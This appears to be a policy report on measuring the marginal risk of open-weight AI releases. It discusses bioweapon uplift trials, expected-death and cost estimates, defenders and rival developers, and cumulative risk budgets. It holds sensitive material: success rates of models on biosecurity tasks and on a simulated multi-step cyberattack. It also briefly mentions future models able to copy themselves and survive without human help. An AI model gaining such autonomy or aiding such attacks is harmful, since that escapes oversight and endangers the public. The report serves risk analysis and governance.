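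The attacker's time and knowledge determine which test result is relevant. In Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanied the company's first open-weight model, Beam averaged 27.9% on a computer-based biosecurity task and came eleventh of 13 open models. When only the best of each model's three attempts counted, Beam scored 51.6% and came fifth. The second result is more relevant to an attacker who has time to repeat the task and knows enough to recognise the best answer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with university-level training in biology may gain more from a model than novices do, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers.

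### Which quantities anyone has measured

Most tests provide evidence about the chance of success, usually for only one stage of an attack. The quality of evidence about the number of attempts and the damage depends on the threat. Cyberattacks are common enough for assessors to check their forecasts. If they predict a tenfold rise in losses and losses stay level, they know that something in their risk model is wrong. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports separately how AI affects attackers' success, the volume of attacks and the choice of targets, so readers can see which contributes most to the total.

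Biological attacks that cause epidemics are too rare for such checks. Their absence puts only a loose upper limit on the risk. Fifty years without an attack of this kind are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a yearly chance of nearly 6%.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) works through the full calculation for one threat, an individual or very small group that sets out to cause an epidemic. Righetti supposes that AI enables another 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The central estimate of the yearly chance of such an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

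Experiments could test whether AI provides those two skills, but not Righetti's further assumption that graduates able to make a virus would become twice as likely to try, at 0.06 per million a year instead of 0.03. Righetti assumes the same doubling for people without such a degree. If neither rate changed, the increase in risk would be only about half as large.

In Righetti's central estimates, AI help also shifts the danger toward a larger group. At present, about half of the capable people expected to try come from the roughly 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology. With AI help, about 70% come from the 20 million science and engineering graduates, because a small gain in skill has a large effect in a group that size.

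### What the uplift experiments found

The early 2024 studies by RAND and OpenAI found no significant benefit from language models. RAND's study had only 15 teams, and larger experiments have since replaced these studies.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), novices worked in a real laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices tried to solve problems on a computer. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), experts graded written plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Reflection AI ran a much smaller study of written plans before releasing Beam.

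| Study | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, over eight weeks | Language models and internet, or internet alone | 5.2% against 6.6% completed the core tasks; risk ratio 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Language models, or internet alone | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%; odds ratio 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
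| Gupta and colleagues | 527 people with little training | A pre-release model, or a search engine | Material uplift for one of the four weapon types, radiological |
| Reflection AI | 20 novices, for five hours | Beam, or the open-weight Kimi K3 | Mean score 0.4 against 6.6; both medians were zero |

The laboratory trial was the most realistic. Participants attempted tasks resembling steps in making a virus, without instruction, and the models had no safety filters. Only four of the 77 people with language models finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The models may still have helped a little. On one task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range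 from 0.74 to 2.62.

Zhang and colleagues found a much clearer effect, though the headline figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold. Ten of the 57 participants alternated between the two conditions in a fixed pattern instead of being randomised. Language models working alone often outscored the novices using them, which suggests that the novices did not use the models as well as they could have.

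The two results are compatible because answering questions on a computer is different from working with one's hands. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. A large gain on a written test may therefore translate into a much smaller gain in the chance that an attack succeeds.

Gupta and colleagues' study counted an improvement as "material uplift" only if it was statistically significant and worth at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an existing one. A model could therefore help somewhat with the other three weapon types without meeting this standard. Amazon, which ran the study with outside specialists, then added safeguards, and on a retest the model no longer met the standard for radiological weapons either. The retest result would be less reassuring for an open-weight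 model, since users could remove the safeguards.

Reflection AI concluded from its study that neither Beam nor Kimi K3 materially helps novices. But the study had no group working without a model, so it could not show how much either model helps beyond what a search engine provides. It is at most weak evidence that, against a post-AI baseline, Beam adds nothing for people who already have Kimi K3.

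### Why a null result does not rule out a catastrophe

The interval around the laboratory result extends up to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with language models more than doubling the completion rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the language-model group. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Reliably distinguishing a 5% success rate from a 7% one would take about 2,200 people in each group.

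An increase of two percentage points in the chance of success can matter a lot when the damage is large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone makes a serious attempt once every ten years and that success would kill a million people. The two extra points then add 2,000 expected deaths a year.

Small trials with no successes have the same weakness. If none of ten participants succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%. To bring that limit down to one in a thousand, about 3,000 people would have to try and fail.

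Averages also hide the highest scorers, who matter most because a catastrophe may need only one success. In Reflection AI's study, eight of the ten people using Kimi K3 scored zero, but one scored 56, about 85% of the group's total. Reflection AI reasonably treats this person as an outlier who makes the average unreliable, and the same person might have done well without a model. But an assessor worried about rare, capable attackers would want to test many more people like that one.

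Trials can overstate or understate the risk from a real attacker. Hong and colleagues gave participants an equipped laboratory and the materials, and tested the steps separately, so a real attacker would face obstacles that the participants didn't. But a real attacker might also have years to learn to use the models well, whereas 40% of the participants with access to the models never uploaded an image for analysis. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

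METR (2026) proposes that researchers repeat such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies run before each release. A METR staff member helped run this trial, and four new frontier models appeared while it was under way. METR acknowledges that the proposal works only when a company can reverse its release decision, which it cannot do after publishing weights.

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the trial's results before they came out. The median forecast was that 27% of people with language models would complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. After learning of the null result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused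 outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to estimate the risk of an outbreak if a later trial found that language models made novices five times as likely to succeed. The median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold gain in laboratory success only slightly more than doubled the estimated risk. One likely reason is that the forecast covered accidents as well as attacks, and helping novices has little effect on how often professional laboratories have accidents. However, the forecasters' initial estimates varied widely. A quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more.

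### From expected deaths to a decision about release

An essay published online in 2025 uses this kind of calculation to reach a decision. Its author considers open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. The author estimates that they would cause about 100,000 additional deaths a year in expectation, compared with a world in which nobody has published such a model and hosted models with this capability have good safeguards, but stresses that the estimate is uncertain.

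Most of those deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the author assumes killed about 30 million people. The author puts the added chance at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. A 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths is 30,000 expected deaths a year, so 100,000 would require a chance of about 0.33%, or some pandemics much deadlier than COVID-19.

The author values each life at $1 million to $10 million, partly to allow for the wider economic damage, which puts the cost at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset that cost, publishing the weights would have to raise GDP by roughly 0.1% to 1% compared with offering the same model only as a hosted service. The author doubts it would. The result is sensitive to the chance of a pandemic, as the following figures show with the other inputs held fixed.

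| Added chance of a pandemic a year | Expected deaths a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 3,000 | $3 billion to $30 billion |
| 0.1% | 30,000 | $30 billion to $300 billion |
| 0.33% | About 100,000 | $100 billion to $1 trillion |
| 1% | 300,000 | $300 billion to $3 trillion |

None of the trials narrows the estimates in the first column to within a factor of ten. The ordinary benefits of open weights might well exceed the expected harm at the top of the table, but almost certainly would not at the bottom.

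The estimate also describes the effect of having such models at all, so a single release adds less expected harm if misusers have substitutes. For example, if a rival releases an equally capable model three months later, the first release adds about 25,000 expected deaths in total.

Despite the deaths, the author thinks that publishing models at this level probably does more good than harm, because it could help prevent people from losing control of far more capable AI, a larger danger that the author considers roughly 30% likely. Open weights let outside researchers study safety more freely and make the public more aware of what AI can do. In a world of 8 billion people, 100,000 deaths equal a one-in-80,000 chance that everyone dies, measured in expected lives lost. Each year of open access would therefore break even if it reduced the chance of extinction by just one in 80,000.

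The argument is weaker than that low bar makes it look, because nobody can measure so small a change or even be sure of its direction. The author acknowledges that open weights could also help outsiders build more capable AI. One commenter objected that safety researchers mostly use small open models, so they would gain little from the largest ones. The benefit would shrink further if companies gave researchers better access to closed models.

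The author therefore would not campaign for these releases, because they would cause many deaths in expectation for an uncertain gain. But the author thinks people mainly worried about losing control of AI should press companies to keep their safety commitments and be honest about the dangers, rather than campaign against the releases. This advice applies only at this level of capability. The author expects open release to be harmful once models can greatly speed up AI research, copy themselves and survive without human help, or help design new biological weapons.

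### What to report when the probabilities have little support

An assessor who can't defend a single number can give a range. Righetti's 90% range for the scenario with AI help runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave a lower median, 8,000, with a similarly wide range. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* asks experts for a most likely value and an interval for each quantity, then combines them by repeatedly drawing random values. It also mentions a coarser approach, in which the assessor chooses among bands that span orders of magnitude. Even a wide band with stated limits would be more informative than a rating such as Anthropic's "low".

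When an assessor compares two models, the least certain quantities sometimes cancel out. Suppose one model raises an attacker's chance of success by two percentage points and another raises it by five. If the number of attempts and the damage from each successful attack are the same for both models, the second adds two and a half times as much expected harm, whatever those values are. If one model helps novices more and the other helps trained teams more, the comparison depends on how many of each there are. But if the second model helps every type of attacker more, an assessor can call it the more dangerous one without estimating the number of attempts.

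An assessor can also work backwards from the decision to a break-even value. Suppose that publishing a model's weights would bring $10 billion a year more in benefits than hosting it. At the essay's values, a pandemic that killed 30 million people would cost $30 trillion to $300 trillion. Publishing then breaks even if it raises the yearly chance of such a pandemic by between 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 3,000. A developer that publishes on these grounds must believe the true increase is lower.

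The same method can restate that belief in a form that is easier to question. The laboratory trial could easily have missed an increase of two percentage points in attackers' chance of success. If the release caused that increase and every success caused such a pandemic, publishing would be worthwhile only if people made fewer than one serious attempt every 60 years. At the higher value per life, the limit would be one every 600 years. Specialists in terrorism can debate whether attempts are that rare, even if they have no view on the model's test scores.

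## How a release changes what defenders and other developers do

The number of attacks and the damage they do also depend on people who never misuse the model. Defenders may use a newly released model to repair software before anyone attacks it, and a rival developer may use it to build a more dangerous model. Consequential accounting includes these reactions because the release causes them. Life-cycle assessors have had a similar argument since 2008 about how farmers respond when the United States turns corn into fuel.

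### Corn ethanol and the missing farmland

Before 2008, most studies found that corn ethanol produced somewhat less greenhouse gas than gasoline. They subtracted the carbon dioxide that corn absorbs as it grows, but they left out what happens to land elsewhere. If American farmers sell their corn to distilleries instead of feed companies, grain prices rise, and other farmers clear forest and grassland to grow replacement grain.

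*Use of U.S. Croplands for Biofuels Increases Greenhouse Gases* (Searchinger, Heimlich and colleagues, 2008) estimated this effect with a model of world agriculture. An extra 56 billion litres of ethanol a year would use the corn from 12.8 million hectares of American cropland. A by-product of distilling would replace about a third of the lost animal feed, but American grain exports would fall, and countries with lower yields would need more land to replace them. The model predicted 10.8 million hectares of new cropland worldwide, releasing an average of 351 tonnes of CO2 equivalent per hectare.

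Spread over 30 years of fuel production, those emissions came to 104 grams per megajoule of energy in the fuel. Including them raised ethanol's total from 74 grams to 177, compared with 92 for gasoline, so a 20% saving became a 93% increase. Ethanol would need 167 years to offset the emissions from clearing the land.

The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's fuel regulator, began counting land use in 2009, at 30 grams. Ethanol producers wanted it left out until the estimates improved, but CARB replied that leaving it out would mean assuming it was zero. CARB later cut the figure to 19.8, which was still in force in December 2025 according to Growth Energy (2025), an ethanol trade group. The lower figure is uncertain. According to CARB's *Detailed Analysis for Indirect Land Use Change*, it is the average of 30 runs of an economic model, with results from 10.6 to 34.3. Changing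 only the assumption about how much farmers raise yields when prices go up could move the result from 28.1 to 12.1.

In *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard* (2022), Lark, Hendricks and colleagues instead used records of prices and land use to estimate how American farmers had responded to the law that requires ethanol in gasoline, compared with a baseline in which only its weaker 2005 version applied. Their estimate was 38.7 grams, not counting any land outside the United States. They then replaced the estimates for American land in three existing assessments with this figure.

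| Assessment | Ethanol compared with gasoline, originally | With the new figure |
|---|---|---|
| US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), forecast for 2022 | 21.4% lower | 24.3% higher |
| California | 23.7% lower | 12.5% higher |
| GREET, a model from Argonne National Laboratory | 42.4% lower | 3.0% lower |

Taheripour, Mueller and colleagues disputed the result in *Comments on “Environmental Outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard”* (2022). Several of them worked at the institutions that developed GREET and California's economic model. They argued that much of the "new" cropland was farmland that had been idle for a few years and had little carbon to lose, so the study had probably overestimated soil carbon losses by a factor of two to eight. They also thought the study had double-counted emissions from nitrogen fertiliser, which made up 9 of the 38.7 grams.

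Lark and colleagues wrote in their *Reply to Taheripour et al* (2022) that they had identified the converted land from a government survey, not from the satellite map that the critics had checked. They added that their soil model drew on many grasslands with a history of farming. On fertiliser, they showed that the EPA's figure for farming leaves out the extra fertiliser use that comes from converting land. This answers the charge of double counting for the EPA's assessment, but not for GREET, which was the critics' main example.

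Even if the critics are right about the fertiliser, that alone would not reverse the EPA result. Removing the 9 grams would still leave ethanol about 15% above gasoline. Also halving the remaining land-use emissions would bring it to about 1% below.

In a second set of comments, which Growth Energy reposted as *DOE Scientists Release Comments Citing Inaccuracies and Misrepresentations from Lark Study* (2022), the critics objected that the results applied to ethanol demand from any source, not to the law in particular. Plevin, Jones and colleagues found in *Choices in land representation materially affect modeled biofuel carbon intensity estimates* (2022) that how a model categorizes land was among the strongest influences on its estimates. In December, Lark and colleagues responded to another group of critics in *Reply to Falconi et al* (2022), writing that studies still varied widely "with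 no convergence toward robust values".

Congress has since excluded indirect land-use change from the calculation of the federal clean-fuel tax credit, according to the IRS (2026). The model for the credit used a land-use figure of 5.75 grams in 2025, and the Energy Department removed it in June 2026, according to KPMG's *DOE releases revised 45ZCF-GREET model used in computing clean fuel production credit* (2026). By CARB's reasoning, leaving it out amounts to assuming that farmers do not respond at all.

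Indirect effects can therefore decide whether the net effect is positive or negative, and estimates of their size depend heavily on the model used to calculate them. The ethanol researchers also had decades of data on harvests and prices, while people assessing AI releases have no comparable data. A developer that counts the help its model gives defenders but ignores the help it gives rivals repeats the mistake of the studies before 2008, which counted the carbon that corn absorbed but not the carbon lost from cleared land.

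### Defenders who use the weights

Defenders can run an open-weight model on their own computers, adapt it to their systems and use it on code that they can't send to another company. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of finding software flaws, predicts that such models will be most useful in the near term for parts of the job, such as sorting suspected flaws, drafting repairs and writing tests. Defenders sometimes need an open model because closed ones refuse to help, as when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the breach mentioned earlier.

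The weights are free to download, but defenders still pay for computing, engineering and checking. If a cheap model raises many false alarms, checking them can cost more than the model saves on searching. The paper therefore recommends comparing the total cost of the work at a fixed standard of quality.

Attackers get the same weights as defenders. Zhang points out that an attacker needs only one successful exploit, while defenders have to guard against all of them. He also cites a 2025 poll in which experts leaned towards thinking that AI favours attackers in the short term. The poll is weak evidence about any particular release, because the balance also depends on who already has something similar.

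*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) measures marginal risk as the delay that withholding a model would impose on each actor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model lets attackers do 4 more units of harm a month and lets defenders prevent 3. If withholding it delays attackers by two months and defenders by six, it avoids 8 units of harm but gives up 18 units of protection, so publishing is better. If defenders already have good hosted models, the delays might be six months for attackers and two for defenders. Withholding then avoids 24 units of harm and gives up only 6 units of protection, so it is the better choice, even though the model is as useful to each side as in the first case.

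### Safety research that needs the weights

Some safety research is impossible through an ordinary API. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, often need access to its parameters and internal activity. Tse and colleagues add that open weights let outsiders check a developer's claims, repeat its experiments and rehearse attacks with the tools a real attacker would use. *TamperBench*, for example, compares 21 models, which the researchers had to be able to modify.

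A release deserves credit only for research that people could not have done with models already available. If a developer says misusers already have an equivalent model, it has to accept that researchers have it too. A release adds most to research when it is unlike anything already public, which is also when it is likely to add most to misuse.

Research also reduces harm only if somebody acts on it. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits of outside scrutiny depend on people having the skills and coordination to respond to the findings. An assessor can count the papers that use a model, but can't yet estimate how many attacks or accidents they prevented.

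### Rivals who build on a release or hurry to match it

Open weights save other developers computing power, money and time. Tse and colleagues list this as a benefit, and for most applications it is one. But the same savings can also help developers build a more dangerous model sooner. Suppose a release directly adds 2 units of harm a year and helps a rival finish a stronger model two months early. If the stronger model adds 12 units a year, those two months add another 2 units, as much as a full year of direct misuse of the original release.

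There is good evidence that developers learn from each other's models. For example, Thinking Machines used data from Kimi K2.5 to train Inkling. It is much harder to find out how much time this saves. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes a fast cycle of releases in early 2025. DeepSeek published an open-weight model comparable to a closed one from OpenAI, then OpenAI and Anthropic moved ahead with new closed models, and a DeepSeek update nearly caught up again. This sequence is consistent with the companies speeding each other up, but also with each following its own schedule.

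Özcan and colleagues report that the code-sharing site GitHub hosted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, 98% more than the year before. This count doesn't show how much risk a single release adds, because most of the projects are probably harmless and many could have used a different model. Developers also can't rely on a licence to control who builds on their work. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but its models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes.

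A release may also push rivals to publish sooner or with weaker safeguards. Two competing models came out while OpenAI was still evaluating gpt-oss, which shows that the field was crowded but not that any developer rushed because of another. A release could also discourage a rival from publishing, if the rival decides that a good free model leaves too little demand for its own. Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks despite strong competition. An increase in risk seems more likely than a decrease, but estimating it would require companies' internal release schedules from before and after a competitor's announcement.

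### When a safer model earns a displacement credit

A developer might also claim that its safer open model will draw users away from a less safe one, and subtract the harm avoided from the release's estimated marginal risk. Life-cycle assessment uses the same reasoning, called substitution.

The claim that releasing a safer model reduces harm by drawing users away from a less safe one may hold for accidents among ordinary users, who mostly run a model as they find it. Tse and colleagues note that even add-on filters, which anyone with the weights can switch off, help prevent accidental misuse. Suppose the less safe model causes 10 serious accidents a year per million users and the new one causes 4. If 300,000 people switch, there are 1.8 fewer accidents a year. But if the release also attracts 200,000 people who would otherwise have used no model, they add 0.8 accidents a year, and the net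 reduction falls to 1. With 450,000 such users, there is no net reduction.

A developer can't claim credit for reducing harm from determined misusers, however safe the published version of its model is, because they can remove the safeguards from both the new model and the existing one and use whichever works better. Suppose an attack succeeds 4% of the time with the existing model. If the new model raises this to 5% with its safeguards removed, attackers switch and harm increases. If the new model's rate is only 3%, they keep using the old model, which nobody can recall, and harm stays the same.

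Some people fall between these groups. They might misuse whatever model they have but wouldn't look for a modified one. A safer default could stop them, at least until someone sends them an uncensored copy.

### Whether defences can keep up

Tse and colleagues discuss defensive effects under the heading of societal resilience, which they define as a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm caused by AI. Their examples include using AI to help detect cyberattacks, teaching people to recognise misinformation, and requiring companies that make DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences.

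In one framework, the risk a release creates depends on the model's abilities, the people who might misuse it and the setting in which they use it. Society's resilience determines how much of that risk it can absorb. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable later, once defences have improved.

Some argue that open weights can strengthen resilience in ways that closed models can't, because defenders can adapt the models to local needs and respond faster. But they say overall risk will fall only if defences improve and spread faster than open-weight models improve and reach attackers.

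This condition is hardest to meet just after a release, because attackers can start at once while repairs take time to spread. Suppose a model can exploit a new kind of flaw, and defenders fix a tenth of the remaining vulnerable systems each month. After six months, about 53% are still vulnerable, and after a year about 28%. If defenders had the model six months before everyone else, only about 53% of the systems would still be vulnerable when attackers got it. With a head start of two weeks, as with GLM-5.3, about 95% would still be vulnerable.

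The framework has no way to measure resilience and relies on developers' holistic judgement instead. It also refers to the resilience of "the receiving society", but anyone in the world can download the weights. A release that one country could absorb will also reach countries with weaker hospitals and older computer networks. A developer should take credit only for the resilience that its release adds. If a government would have required checks on DNA orders anyway, those checks belong in the baseline.

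### Which effects an assessor can estimate now

The evidence supports rough numbers for a few of these effects. For the others, an assessor can give only a direction.

| Reaction to the release | Likely effect on harm | What an assessor can do now |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders repair software with the model | Reduces it | Estimate it from the flaws fixed and the time repairs take |
| Ordinary users switch from a less safe model | Reduces it, unless many new users also arrive | Estimate it from surveys, hosting data and accident rates |
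| Determined misusers switch models | Does not reduce it | Give no credit |
| Rivals build on the weights | Can increase it | Estimate the months saved for known cases, otherwise give a direction |
| Rivals publish sooner | Probably increases it | Give a direction |
| Researchers study the model | Reduces it if somebody acts on the findings | Give a direction |
| Society becomes more resilient | Reduces it if defences keep pace | Give a direction and state the condition |

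Effects that an assessor can't measure can still change the decision to release a model. Suppose direct misuse adds 2 units of harm a year, and the measurable defensive repairs and avoided accidents prevent 0.5 units. The release then reduces harm only if research and resilience prevent more than 1.5 units plus any harm that faster rivals add. A developer that publishes because it expects those benefits to be large enough should explain why, and should apply the same standard of evidence to the harm from faster rivals.

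## Whether small increases add up to an unacceptable total

A developer that estimates all these effects correctly still knows only what its own release adds. Suppose a regulator lets each release add up to 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and over two years several companies release twelve models that add 0.1 points each. Every release is within the limit, but together they add 1.2 points, six times the limit for a single release. If the risk then stayed at that level, the added 1.2 points alone would mean about an 11% chance of a catastrophe over the next ten years.

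A baseline that absorbs each release hides the sum. If the yearly risk starts at 0.3%, the record looks like this:

| Release | Risk before | Risk after | Increase over the latest baseline | Increase over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| Sixth | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.1 points | 0.6 points |
| Twelfth | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.1 points | 1.2 points |

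The regulator checks only the fourth column, which never changes.

Small increases are also hard to detect, as the laboratory trial described earlier showed. If no available test can detect an increase below 0.2 points, twelve assessors could each truthfully report that they found none.

A developer can also get a large increase past the limit by dividing it. A model that adds 0.6 points would fail, but four successive versions that add 0.15 each would pass. This could happen without any intent to evade the limit, since many companies release frequent small updates. Tse and colleagues would have developers re-test a model after any material change to its training data, architecture, tools or form of release, but a series of changes could escape re-testing if each was too small to count as material. The regulator could instead apply the limit to the total increase from everything one developer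 had released in the past year. That would catch the four versions, but not four developers who each released a model that added 0.15 points.

A limit expressed as a percentage of existing risk allows larger increases as the risk grows. If each release is allowed to raise the risk by a tenth of its current level, twelve releases can roughly triple it and twenty-four can increase it almost tenfold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warned about this exponential growth. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

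The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the slow build-up of risk a "boiling frog" scenario. It proposes that companies or regulators set a stable limit for tolerable risk before they assess marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats that increases over successive releases can compound into a substantial total even if each one looks acceptable, and Tse and colleagues cite the 2026 report on this point. All three sources describe this build-up as a possibility but do not show that it has happened.

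### Slow erosion and sudden collapse

Williams and colleagues distinguish two ways in which comparison with competitors could erode safety standards. In the gradual version, several companies each add a little risk and judge their own contribution correctly, but nobody notices the total. This can happen even when all the companies mean well. The sudden version is the race to the bottom described earlier, which starts when one company drops its safeguards and the others quickly follow. This is easier to see, so it is more likely to provoke an immediate public backlash.

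A company can defect without being reckless. Williams and colleagues point out that Meta's 2025 framework let the company weigh a model's benefits as well as its risks, which might lead it to choose weaker safeguards. Competitors could then cite those safeguards to justify weakening their own. The same problem can arise without a defector if each company counts the models it expects from its competitors, as in the earlier example of two companies that both published. Koessler and colleagues also warn of this danger.

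OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the laxer developer seems to guard against both. To test this, suppose that three companies host equally capable models, each of which would enable 10 units of harm a year without safeguards, and that misusers rarely switch models. Companies A and B have made OpenAI's promise and C has not. The percentages are the share of harm that each company's safeguards prevent.

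| | A | B | C | Total harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 90% | 90% | 3 units |
| After round one | 65% | 65% | 60% | 11 units |
| After round two | 35% | 35% | 30% | 20 units |

In each round, C cuts its safeguards first, and A and B follow but stay five points above C. A and B keep their promise throughout, yet harm rises from 3 units to 20. If they had kept their safeguards at 90%, harm would have risen only to 9. The promise sets a minimum that falls whenever C's safeguards do. It would have stopped the race only if C had made it too, because then no company could have cut first.

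The promise is no better at preventing gradual erosion. Suppose C drops to 60% and stays there, while A and B fall to 65% in steps of five points. Each step adds only half a unit, but the ten steps together raise the total from 6 units to 11.

OpenAI also requires that relaxing its safeguards not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and this condition should help more. In the first round, A's cut alone adds 2.5 units, so the condition would probably rule it out if applied honestly. But the half-unit steps might pass, because companies would still have to decide what counts as a "meaningful" increase, as Williams and colleagues note.

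The condition would also permit the large cuts if misusers switched easily. They would all use C's model anyway, so A and B could relax their safeguards without adding harm. But if C restored its safeguards to 90% after round two, misusers would move to A and B, and harm would fall only from 21 units to 19.5. If A and B had kept their safeguards, it would have fallen to 3. None of OpenAI's conditions requires it to restore its safeguards when a competitor improves its own. Adding that requirement, which is this report's own suggestion, would make such a collapse easier to reverse.

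### When later releases add little

Those who compare releases with today's models can reply that the argument assumes each of the twelve releases adds 0.1 points. Tse and colleagues observe that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. If all twelve models are equivalent and misusers can switch freely between them, the first adds 0.1 points and the other eleven add nothing. If each adds half as much as the one before, the total never reaches 0.2 points, however many companies publish. In the case of three developers who could each cause the same disaster, from a comment on *marginal risk is bs*, each developer likewise adds much less risk than the one before.

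This reply is correct about substitutes, but the increases still need to be added up. When assessors measure each release against the models already public, and nothing else changes, the increases must sum to the change in the total. For the three equivalent models discussed earlier, the increases are 10, 0 and 0 units. If each company also counts the models it expects competitors to publish, the increases can add up to less than the change in the total. A regulator that wants to track the total should therefore accept only baselines made up of models already available.

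Successive models add less and less risk if they help with the same tasks and misusers can easily substitute one for another. The increases stay large and keep adding up if each model makes a new kind of attack possible, lets more people carry out an existing one, or harms its own users. Better defences can offset the added risk in either case. Both patterns can also occur in a single release. GLM-5.3, for example, gave misusers little extra help with finding software flaws but more with exploiting them.

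Test results suggest that cyber capabilities have accumulated. Anterola and colleagues collected results from AISI's simulated 32-step attack. GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps in August 2024, with a smaller computing budget than the later models. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 11 steps in November 2025, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 in February 2026, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview each averaged 22 in April. None of the earlier models completed the attack, but GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten. An assessor who counted only completed attacks would have recorded no increase for 20 months, then a large one. These are closed models tested on a practice network, so the results show growing capability rather than growing harm, but they are inconsistent with the view that each model merely replaces the last.

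### Publishing and reviewing the total

The simplest remedy is to publish an absolute risk figure beside each marginal one. Anthropic's reporting rules come closest to this, although its reports give ratings such as "low" instead of numbers. With both, a reader of the twelfth assessment would see that the release added 0.1 points and that the yearly risk had reached 1.5%. But the figures are comparable only if companies use the same baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* suggests that the lack of a shared baseline may worsen the gradual build-up of risk and give a false sense of safety.

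Tse and colleagues propose that developers periodically review whether cumulative trends in capability have changed the appropriate threshold for release. A developer could then lower its threshold after several releases that each stayed under it. The review would work better if it covered the whole industry, because one developer's record would include only a few of the twelve steps. Williams and colleagues think gradual erosion is especially plausible when no regulator or other body monitors the total.

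### Limits on the rate and on the total

A regulator could also limit how much risk all releases together may add in a given period. This is an original proposal. Suppose the limit is 0.3 points in any twelve months. The companies in the first example add 0.6 points a year, so they would have to halve their pace. A developer could not get around the limit by splitting a model into four versions, because all four would count towards it. But the total would still reach 1.2 points after four years. A rate limit gives defenders time, but the total stays steady only if they remove risk as fast as new releases add it.

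The closest real proposal concerns the speed of AI development. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Its central request, quoted by Willison (2026), is for the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. These tools would provide the means to slow down, but the request does not include a particular limit. OpenAI agreed that the world may at some point need to pace AI progress, in a statement quoted by Zvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

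A risk budget limits the total itself. *CENTRY* (2026) describes one for a single AI system, in which the allowance is the sum of the maximum acceptable risks from its datasets, hardware and models:

B = B(datasets) + B(hardware) + B(models)

The system is acceptable only if its estimated risk is no greater than the budget, B. Its operators keep updating their estimate of how much of the budget each part has used. This report extends the idea to a budget shared among companies. If the budget were 1 point above a fixed baseline, the first ten of the twelve releases would use it up. The eleventh would have to wait until defences improved or somebody withdrew a hosted model. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so an open release could take up its part of the budget for as long as the model remained useful to people who misuse it.

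Dividing the risk budget raises the earlier problem of shares. If the regulator counts each release's marginal risk against the budget, the first of three equivalent models uses 10 units and the other two use none, so every developer has a reason to wait for another to release first. Shapley shares would assign each developer a third of the 10 units, but the regulator would have to return some of the first developer's units whenever an equivalent model was released.

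Someone also has to choose the size of the budget. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) defines risk tolerance as the aggregate risk that society will accept from AI systems. It says developers currently set this level implicitly, through the safeguards they choose, and recommends that they state it openly after consulting the public and regulators. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored almost every company below 10% on defining its risk tolerance, and found none that expressed it as a combination of probability and severity.

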